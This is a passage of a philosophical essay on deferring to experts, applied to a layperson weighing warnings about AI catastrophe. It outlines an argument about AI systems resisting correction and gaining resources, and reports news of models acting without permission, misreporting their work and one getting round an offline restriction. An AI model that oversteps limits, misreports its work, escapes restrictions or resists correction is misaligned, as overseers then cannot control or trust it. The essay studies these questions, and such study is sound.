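A judge meets these conditions if she keeps a defendant's criminal record from the jurors so that it doesn't bias them against him. The nurse who says only "six units" does not meet them, because she hasn't stopped the man from finding out why. She would meet them if she hid the leaflet because she expected him to misread it. A doctor who hides a drug's side effects so that a patient will take it is acting for his health, not to improve his beliefs, so she needs a different justification.

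Following Pritchard, Croce counts true beliefs, better understanding and stronger intellectual virtues among the possible benefits of paternalism. Paternalism can therefore aim at true belief or at understanding. A judge may withhold evidence so that the jurors reach a true verdict, while a geometry teacher may withhold the method for solving a problem so that her pupil learns to think it through.

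Croce uses a fictional mathematician, Everyt Solved, to show that being right isn't enough to justify interfering. The mathematician's student, Joseph, is working on a problem that Max Dehn solved in 1900. Joseph knows that a solution exists but not what it is, and he has decided to work as if nobody had solved the problem so that he will understand it thoroughly. Everyt stops at his desk and tells him the answer before he can say a word. He gains a true belief, which he could have got by looking up the answer at any time, but loses the chance to find the answer himself.

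Croce thinks a person is justified in interfering with someone else only if she has strong reasons to believe that this will benefit him more than the alternatives would, and other considerations, such as his feelings or his trust in her, don't count against it. To judge this, she needs novice-oriented abilities more than expertise. For example, Emma, who works in recruitment, has noticed that her colleague Frank is biased against women, so she gives him applications with the names removed. Croce thinks she is justified, although she knows no more about recruitment than Frank does. In another version, Emma does the same thing but knows that Frank is suspicious of his colleagues and that the trick will damage his trust in her. Croce thinks she is then not justified.

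Some people will object that any such interference violates a person's right to run his own inquiries. Croce reports two answers. Emma Bullock holds that this right matters but that other reasons can outweigh it, and Pritchard holds that losing a little autonomy now may give a person more later. For example, a pupil who has to struggle with geometry this year may need less help next year. Croce leaves open whether epistemic paternalism is justified in general.

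Croce's conditions make it hard for the nurse to justify hiding the leaflet. She could explain it to the man instead, which usually leaves him better informed, and if he finds out that she hid it, he may stop believing her about the dose. The judge has a better excuse for not consulting the jurors, because asking whether they would prefer not to hear about a criminal record would tell them that there might be one. The nurse can ask the man whether he wants the reasons now, later, or not at all, and if she does what he asks, she isn't being paternalistic.

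### When each aim is the better one

Some patients will answer that they don't know, so it helps to have an idea of when an explanation is worth the trouble. A rough calculation brings out what matters. Suppose a person will have *n* further questions and can either ask the authority each time, at a cost of *k* in time and effort, or learn enough to answer them himself, at a single cost of *c*. If he asks, he gets the right answer with probability *a*. If he relies on what he has learned, he gets it with probability *u*, which is usually lower. Each mistake costs him *s*. Learning is the better choice when

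*n* × [*k* − (*a* − *u*) × *s*] > *c*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the diabetic needs 10 hours to learn and that each call to the nurse takes 15 minutes. He is right 95% of the time if he calls and 90% if he doesn't, and each mistake makes him feel ill for an hour. Answering a question himself saves him the 15-minute call but adds, on average, 3 minutes of illness, so he gains 12 minutes per question. He recovers the 10 hours after 50 questions, which takes about 17 days at one question per meal and three meals a day. The caller with the single question about his mother would never recover the 10 hours.

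Higher stakes weaken the case for relying on oneself when an authority is available. If the diabetic lost five hours to each mistake instead of one, his extra mistakes would use up all the time he saved by not calling, so he would gain no time by no longer asking, however many questions he had.

But high stakes favour learning when he can't reach anyone. Suppose he is hiking without a phone signal, and without the 10 hours of learning he would guess right only 60% of the time. Learning then prevents three mistakes in every ten questions. It saves more time than it took after 34 questions if each mistake wastes an hour, and after 7 if each wastes five hours. This is why nurses teach diabetics to recognize and treat low blood sugar themselves, even though a mistake can be fatal.

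When an authority knows far more than a layperson, the layperson will find it harder to learn from him and can hope for less accuracy, which favours deference. He can narrow the gap by going to someone whose knowledge is closer to his own. Most diabetics, for example, learn about insulin from a nurse rather than from the biochemists who study it.

The calculation leaves out the value of understanding for its own sake, which can make a subject worth learning even if a person will never have to make a decision about it. It also treats all the questions alike, but the diabetic can learn to handle ordinary meals and exercise himself and still call the nurse when he is ill or about to have an operation. To do this he needs to know the limits of his understanding, and the experiments suggest that people are bad at judging these without help. A good teacher will therefore spend some of the 10 hours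 teaching him when to call.

When there is very little time, the authority should give her instruction first. If the diabetic collapses at work, a paramedic on the phone will tell a colleague what to do, and the colleague should do it without asking why. Once the ambulance has left, the colleague may want to know what happened, particularly if he shares an office with the diabetic and might have to help again.

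## Accepting conclusions about AI risk without grasping the arguments

A postman reads about a one-sentence warning that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. The signatories, who include many well-known AI researchers, want the world to make reducing the risk of human extinction from AI a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The postman recognizes the name of Geoffrey Hinton, who has since won a Nobel Prize, and comes to believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. He has no idea how, because the signatories gave no reasons.

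Zagzebski, Jäger and Croce developed their accounts with doctors, teachers and grandmothers in mind, so applying them to the postman takes some extrapolation, as well as some idea of what he is missing.

### One argument for the conclusion

There are several arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list from a research group that studies the future of AI, includes one about highly capable systems whose goals conflict with human welfare. With one step spelled out more fully, it goes like this:

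1. People will build AI systems that pursue goals over long tasks.
2. Some of these systems will have goals that differ from the ones their developers intended.
3. Many goals give a system reason to resist correction and to gain resources.
4. Some of these systems will be able enough to succeed.

If all four are true, AI systems could take control of the future away from people.

A system can pursue a goal in this sense without feeling or wanting anything. A travel program does so if it tries a second airline when the first has no seats. The second step depends on how developers make these systems. They mostly train a system by rewarding behaviour they like, rather than writing its goals down, and it may learn something slightly different from what they intended. If they reward reports that look finished, the system may learn to make reports look finished.

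The third step relies on what safety researchers call instrumental convergence, which Severin Field defines as the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main objectives are. A system that has to cut a warehouse's costs and one that has to win a chess match will both fail if someone switches them off halfway, and both might do better with more computing power, so neither has to be hostile to anyone to pursue these subgoals.

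The fourth step is about ability. A catastrophe requires systems that can get past the people and defences in their way, because owners will notice and stop a system that resists correction clumsily.

The postman could check the third step by thinking about it, much as the pupil could see for himself that a tilted orange gets more light on one half. The postman would have to take most of the second and fourth steps on trust, because they depend on how training works and on what future systems will be able to do.

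The conclusion is only that a catastrophe could happen, and how likely it is depends on all four steps. Suppose someone gives the first step a probability of 90%. He gives the second 50% if the first is true, the third 50% if the first two are, and the fourth 40% if the other three are. The chance that all four are true is then

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.09,

or 9%. These numbers are invented, and AI could also cause a catastrophe in other ways, so this is the chance of a catastrophe by one route. But they show how the steps work together. If he came to think that the fourth step had a probability of only 4% and left the other figures alone, the total would drop to 0.9%. Even if he were certain of the other three, it would be no more than 4%.

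### What he can't do without the steps

The postman tells his brother-in-law about the warning, and his brother-in-law says that if a computer misbehaves, you switch it off. This is a reasonable reply, and 35% of the AI experts surveyed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly. The postman can only answer that a Nobel laureate is worried. Someone who had grasped the third step could answer that a system with a reason to avoid being switched off might also have a reason to hide its misbehaviour, and could then argue with the brother-in-law about whether a system could get away with that.

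He will also find it hard to judge what should be done. A law that makes companies label AI-generated pictures may be a good idea, but it affects none of the four steps. Limiting how long a system may work without human approval bears on the first step, and testing whether systems follow their instructions bears on the second. If he doesn't understand the steps, he may support any measure that is said to make AI safer.

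His biggest difficulty is with the news, which has something about AI nearly every week. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), the company said the model had fallen slightly short of its safety standard.

In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes carried on with a task without asking the user's permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had and hadn't done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal's original story. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor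 in two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal didn't name. However, it gave up less often when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

The postman may read too much into this by taking it as proof that he was right. His brother-in-law may do the same by taking it as proof that the companies have things under control, since OpenAI found the problem and kept the model back.

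The case mainly supports the second step. OpenAI wanted a model that stayed within its limits and told users the truth about its work, but despite OpenAI's efforts the model sometimes did neither. The case also slightly supports the first step, because OpenAI designed the model to do long, difficult tasks with little human help.

Even the second step is less well supported than it may seem. A new employee who orders spare parts without asking has exceeded his authority, but he and his boss both want the machine repaired. Astra may have gone wrong in a similar way. According to Mint, OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it within its limits. A model that has learned never to give up on a task may overstep without having any goal that conflicts with the user's.

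The case offers very little support for the third step. None of these reports describes the model trying to avoid correction or gather resources for later. Inaccurate reports from a model make it harder to correct, whatever their cause, but it matters a great deal whether the model was hiding something or was just bad at describing its work.

The case has little bearing on the fourth step. The testers noticed the problem, and the company stopped the release. That is mildly reassuring about this model, but it is little evidence about a later one that is capable enough to behave well whenever someone is testing it.

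Other events that month bear on other steps. Mint reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, reached the level the company calls critical in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown weaknesses in secure systems and work out how to attack them without a person guiding each move. This is evidence about ability. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model, still in training, got round a restriction meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. This is closer to the third step, because the system obtained a resource its developers had denied it. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, so here too people were able to intervene.

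Someone who knew the steps might raise his probability for the second from 50% to 60% after reading about GPT-6.1 Astra. In the invented example, his total would rise from 9% to 10.8%. That is a real but small change, and the postman can't tell whether it is real or how large it is.

His belief may still be all he needs if he only has to choose between two candidates, one of whom takes the risk seriously, just as the patient with the elderly mother needed only the number of days. But if he wants to follow the subject, he is more like the diabetic, who keeps meeting cases his nurse never mentioned.

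### Who grasps the argument

Many people who work on AI may be in a similar position to the postman. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 replied. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated how familiar they were with various ideas, from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

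All of them had some familiarity with machine learning algorithms, but 63% (70% of academics) had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. Just 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which doesn't fit the paper's table.) A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, the challenge of getting AI systems to pursue what people value, which is roughly the subject of the second step.

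Field measured familiarity with terms, which isn't the same as understanding. A researcher may have thought carefully about why a system would avoid being switched off without knowing the term for it. Far more respondents agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced systems (51%) than knew the term well. Some may have worked this out themselves, and others may have picked it up as the postman picked up his belief. Respondents also rated their own familiarity, and people tend to overrate how well they could explain something.

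Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted answered, so people interested in AI safety may be overrepresented.

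The survey also included an experiment in which each respondent read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was an ordinary magazine article about AI that mentioned neither extinction nor superhuman systems. Respondents found Russell's text the most convincing, but their views on the risk hardly changed, whichever text they read. One short passage may be too little to change the mind of someone who has worked in the field for years.

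Members of the public didn't move much either. In 2024, AI Impacts showed arguments to about 570 Americans in four polls, 500 of them in the main one. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* calls the project "small and scrappy" and doesn't claim to have analysed the data carefully. The participants first estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose much of its power. Their average answer was 24%, and half of them said 11% or more, so many people accept some version of the postman's conclusion before anybody has shown them an argument. (They may not mean it quite literally. One reader commented that the world would look different if the typical person really expected such odds.)

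Each participant then read one argument, answered questions about it and gave a second estimate. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged.

One of the texts was a control. AI Impacts presented it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it was about how much AI might contribute to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling. Some may have meant that they found the claim about music believable. Others apparently didn't notice that it gave them no reason to be afraid, so their high ratings for the real arguments don't show that they followed those.

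In the first poll, the researchers listed counterarguments under each argument. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and twelve didn't change theirs. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. Lowering an estimate after reading a good objection is sensible, but a person who grasps the argument can also ask which step the objection attacks and whether anyone has answered it. One commenter under the post proposed following each counterargument with a reply, but acknowledged that this might just reverse the result again.

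The argument from expert opinion, which is essentially what persuaded the postman, did worst at raising people's estimates. The same reader suggested that this may be because people believed it, which is a better explanation than that laypeople don't care what experts think. The text mentioned that experts give extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%, so someone who had started at 11% or 24% and then deferred to them would lower his estimate.

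### What a list of signatures gives a layperson

On Zagzebski's account, the postman's belief can be rational, provided he conscientiously judges that he is more likely to get the truth by believing what the signatories believe than by trying to work it out himself. It would be odd for him to think he could do better on his own, since he delivers letters for a living and many of the signatories have spent their careers on AI. Keren would add that he needs grounds for thinking that they have good reasons, and their careers are some evidence of that.

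A layperson has a harder time judging the signatories of a statement on AI risk than judging a radiologist. A radiologist has a track record, but nobody has one for predicting catastrophes caused by AI. The layperson can only go by indirect signs, such as prizes and the number of people who agree.

The number of signatures is also weaker evidence than he may think. Signing a sentence takes a minute, and he can't tell from a signature whether the person has worked through the argument or is trusting Hinton. Like the virologist who copied her colleague, someone who signs on another person's word adds little evidence. Field's respondents aren't the signatories, but if so many accomplished researchers are unfamiliar with the third step, some of those who sign warnings may be too.

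The signatories agreed that the risk of extinction from AI deserves priority, but they didn't say how likely extinction was, and experts' estimates range from practically zero to 99%. The postman can therefore rely on them in believing that AI could cause a catastrophe and that governments should work to prevent one, but not in believing that AI will probably kill everyone.

Jäger would find much more missing. The signatories have given the postman a reason to share their belief, but they haven't helped him weigh any reasons of his own. No one has acted as a Socratic authority for him on this question. He may also have an illusion of balance. Suppose he believes, as many people do, that computers only do what people tell them to. This conflicts with the second step, but he hasn't noticed because he has never seen that step. A Socratic authority could ask him whether anyone told the program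 on his phone exactly which words to suggest, and go on from there to what training is.

The signatories have a stronger claim to be authorities under Jäger's wider definition, which counts anyone who can and will help a person reach his own goals. If the postman's goal was only to learn whether to take the risk seriously, they have helped him reach it.

For Croce, it matters that the signatories have no relationship with the postman. They may be experts, because they understand AI and can contribute to research on it, without being authorities for him. The case isn't clear-cut, since they wrote for the public in words anyone can follow, which shows some sensitivity to what laypeople need. This makes them authorities of belief at most, because they didn't use the other novice-oriented abilities, such as working out what readers already think.

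Someone who isn't an expert can also help others understand an argument. Suppose the postman's niece teaches physics at a school and has read two books about AI risk. On Croce's account she is no expert, since she couldn't answer any open question in the field. But she knows that her uncle imagines a robot that hates people, so she begins by asking whether a chess program would do better if he couldn't unplug it, and whether it would have to hate him for that to be true. She may be an authority of understanding for him if she has the facts right and understands the argument better than he does. He can test her a little by asking which step of the argument the next piece of news affects, and seeing whether her answers hold up as more news comes out.

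Most of what the public can read about AI risk explains more than a statement signed by experts, but less than a conversation with someone who understands the arguments. The International AI Safety Report, which a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes for governments, explains the evidence, but it is so long that few members of the public will have time to read it. Books, essays and magazine articles are shorter, but their writers can't tell what a particular reader has misunderstood.

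Different audiences also need different explanations. Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI researchers in 2022, and Field reports that they preferred technical material by other machine-learning researchers to philosophical arguments. Laypeople in the AI Impacts polls responded most to arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, and less to arguments about new agents with bad goals. An explainer for laypeople might therefore start with a familiar example, such as companies racing to release products before they are ready. But the laypeople only raised their estimates of the risk, and nobody checked whether they had understood the argument any better than the others.

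### Whether building AI makes someone an expert on its risks

The postman assumed that people who build AI know whether it is dangerous. Field doubts this and quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who says that AI researchers usually specialize in one branch of the subject, which doesn't make them experts in the others, including safety. Similarly, a software developer isn't necessarily an expert in cybersecurity.

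That seems right, but more so for some steps than others. People who train AI systems know better than anybody how often a system learns something other than what they intended, so they are well placed to judge the second step. They have no special advantage on the third, which is about what follows from having a goal, and a philosopher or an economist might judge it just as well. The fourth depends partly on what systems can do now, which they know a good deal about. It also depends on how well banks, laboratories, armies and governments can defend themselves, and few people who build AI know much about that.

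Specialists in AI safety are the obvious alternative, since they have thought about all four steps. In Field's survey, they were much more familiar with safety concepts than the other respondents, and slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts. But people choose this work partly because they already find the argument convincing, so agreement among safety researchers is weaker evidence for it than it would be if they had entered the field without a view. People who build AI for a living, on the other hand, have a financial reason to think it is safe.

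The answer depends heavily on which experts are asked. Field asked respondents whether people overstate catastrophic risks, on a five-point scale where five meant strong agreement. The safety researchers averaged 1.57, the academics 3.27 and the people in industry 3.57. There were only about ten safety researchers, so their average is rough. Croce's account of expertise doesn't settle which group to ask, because he leaves open where one field ends and the next begins.

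Perhaps no single person is an expert on the whole argument. Signatures from people in different fields could then have value that one person's word lacks, if each signatory had judged the steps she knows about. The engineers Croce describes get their result this way, by combining tests that different members of the team have done. But the signatories of the 2023 warning only endorsed the same sentence, and a reader can't tell which parts of the argument any of them had checked.

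### The layperson who dismisses the risk

The brother-in-law also relies on an expert. He once heard on the radio that Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, considers the idea absurd. He took LeCun's word for it and stopped thinking about the matter. Field lists LeCun among those who believe the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe is effectively zero.

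A man who accepts LeCun's reassurances about AI is in much the same position as the postman who accepts warnings about it. On Zagzebski's account, his belief is rational if he was as conscientious as the postman in judging that LeCun is more likely to be right than he is. On Jäger's, no Socratic authority has helped him either. On Croce's, LeCun may be an expert without being an authority for him. None of these accounts gives either man a reason to treat warnings and reassurances differently.

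The brother-in-law has one reason of his own, that people can switch computers off. But he doesn't know how strong it is, and the authority he trusts hasn't told him. In Field's survey, 15% of those who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. This suggests that the people who have thought most about supervising such systems tend to find his reason weaker than he does, though it doesn't prove him wrong.

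Experts' objections also mostly target particular steps. When Field asked respondents what they considered the biggest misconception about the risk, one wrote that today's language models have no motivations or objectives, which is an objection to the first two steps. Another wrote that the current approach won't lead to general AI, which bears on the fourth. Evidence against one objection may not weaken the other. If systems that work for days on their own become common, the first objection will look weaker, but the second may still hold. Neither the brother-in-law nor the postman can follow this.

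The only real difference between them is that the postman thinks a catastrophe is possible, while his brother-in-law thinks the chance is practically nil. When experts disagree, the first belief needs less support than the second. Suppose a layperson thinks it 80% likely that the sceptics are right and the chance of catastrophe is zero, and 20% likely that the worried experts are right and the chance is 10%. He should then put the chance at 2%, which is small but far too large to ignore if the catastrophe would kill everyone.

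This reasoning needs some care, since a person could use it to justify worrying about almost anything that alarms a few professors. It works here because the worried experts are more than a tiny fringe. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% thought that people generally overstate these risks. At least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, because a risk can be smaller than the loudest people claim and still deserve attention.

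### Whether asking for understanding is a way to ignore warnings

Someone might object that emphasizing understanding gives people an excuse to ignore warnings. If engineers tell the people who live below a dam to leave tonight because it may burst, nobody should stay home until he has learned soil mechanics. If someone had wanted to stay anyway, his request for an explanation would look like a pretext.

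The objection is right about the dam, and all of the accounts are consistent with it. Jäger and Croce both allow that an authority's word is a reason to believe her, so the residents can leave first and ask questions afterwards, like the colleague of the diabetic who collapsed at work.

A demand for understanding is most suspicious when a person applies it to only one side. If the brother-in-law refuses to worry until somebody explains exactly how a catastrophe would happen, but accepted LeCun's reassurance without any explanation, then he isn't seeking understanding. The same is true of a person who demands a full account of why AI should be safe but accepts every warning without one.

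Governments would also be unwise to wait for the public to understand the arguments before acting, because most people will probably never grasp all four steps. Two thirds of the participants in the main AI Impacts poll didn't change their estimates at all after reading an argument, and Field's experts barely changed their views.

But the warning about AI is less specific about what to do than the one about the dam. The engineers tell the residents to leave, and the residents can obey without understanding the reasons. The signatories of the 2023 statement want the world to give the risk priority, but they don't say what that involves. A member of parliament who accepts the statement must still choose between requiring tests, limiting what systems may do on their own, protecting hospitals and power stations against attacks, and doing something else. She can defer to advisers on the details,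 but they will disagree, and to choose between their proposals she needs to know which step each one is supposed to block. The postman has to make far fewer such decisions, so he doesn't need to understand as much.

### Whether a chatbot could explain the arguments

The postman doesn't have a niece who teaches physics, but he could ask a chatbot to take him through the four steps late at night, and it would answer as many questions as he liked. Millions of people now use chatbots to help them interpret the world, according to *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), a paper from Google, and early research suggests that the models are beginning to affect what people believe.

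Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can be an epistemic authority. Testimony usually requires the speaker to intend to communicate something, and today's AI systems probably have no intentions or beliefs. Rico Hauswald proposes changing the concept of epistemic authority so that AI systems can qualify. According to Bell's *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), Hauswald points out that people already defer to things that don't have beliefs or give testimony. Zagzebski similarly conceded that a GPS can be authoritative for a driver.

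Others resist the change. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that AI systems can't have genuine expertise, however accurate they are. Bell thinks revising the concepts does little to settle the questions people care about. Bell would rather treat an AI system as if it were a human speaker wherever that comparison helps.

For the postman, the practical question is whether he should believe what the chatbot tells him. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks that some AI systems do qualify as authorities, but argues against letting their outputs replace one's own reasons. AI systems often don't reveal how they reached an answer or show any hesitation, so users can't easily notice when they are wrong. Lange proposes that a user should hold back from deferring if

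- the question lies outside the area in which people have tested the system;
- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has relevant evidence that the system probably hasn't considered.

If the postman asks a chatbot how likely an AI catastrophe is, the first and third conditions clearly apply. Nobody can have tested the chatbot's accuracy on this question, and human experts disagree about it. So on Lange's view he shouldn't simply adopt the chatbot's number, though he might still learn from its explanation.

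In *ChatGPT, Education, and Understanding*, Malfatti (2025) tested how well a chatbot explains things. She told ChatGPT 4.0 that she had seen wild flamingos at Lake Constance and added, "Weird, right?" Without being asked, the program offered several explanations, such as a flock that had strayed from its usual route and birds that had escaped from a zoo, and suggested whom she could ask. When she wanted to explain the flamingos to a four-year-old, it wrote a version about birds who like to travel. Malfatti says she would without hesitation call a person who answered like this epistemically empathetic. She does not claim that the program has empathy, and she notes that it adapted its answers to types of people, such as an average four-year-old, rather than to individuals.

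The chatbot's answer was also less informative than the ornithologist's, because it listed possible explanations and couldn't tell which was true. Malfatti counts the list in its favour, since a good teacher might do the same when the true explanation is hard to identify. The postman needs something like this list on AI risk, where an honest answer includes several views and the step on which each depends.

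Malfatti also told the program that the Earth is flat. It replied that scientists overwhelmingly agree that it isn't, and encouraged her to examine the evidence. When she asked for help in convincing her friends, it gave her the usual flat-Earth arguments but insisted they were wrong. AI risk is a harder test because there is no comparable consensus to cite. If the program's answer favoured the worried experts or the sceptics, the postman couldn't tell whether it was based on good reasons or on a bias from training.

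The postman also has particular reasons to be careful on this subject. A company that sells AI has an interest in what the public thinks about AI risk, and its chatbot's answers may reflect that interest even if nobody planned it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model gave inaccurate accounts of its own work. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* defends the prediction that AI systems will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes, possibly without being reliably truthful. Such a system could leave him with a mistaken view and a strong feeling of understanding. Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* that people's usual strategies for deciding whether to believe a source don't settle whether to believe a chatbot, because chatbots present a new kind of difficulty.

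How much this matters depends on how the postman uses the chatbot. He has to trust it completely if he asks it whether AI is dangerous, but hardly at all if he asks it to question him about the third step, because he can judge for himself whether a system with a task to finish has a reason to avoid being switched off. He does depend on the chatbot for facts about training and what current systems can do, so he should compare its account with what people who don't work for its maker have written.

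He can then try explaining the argument to his brother-in-law without the chatbot. If he can explain why switching off an AI might not be easy, and can admit that nobody has yet shown the fourth step to be true, he has understood a good part of the argument.
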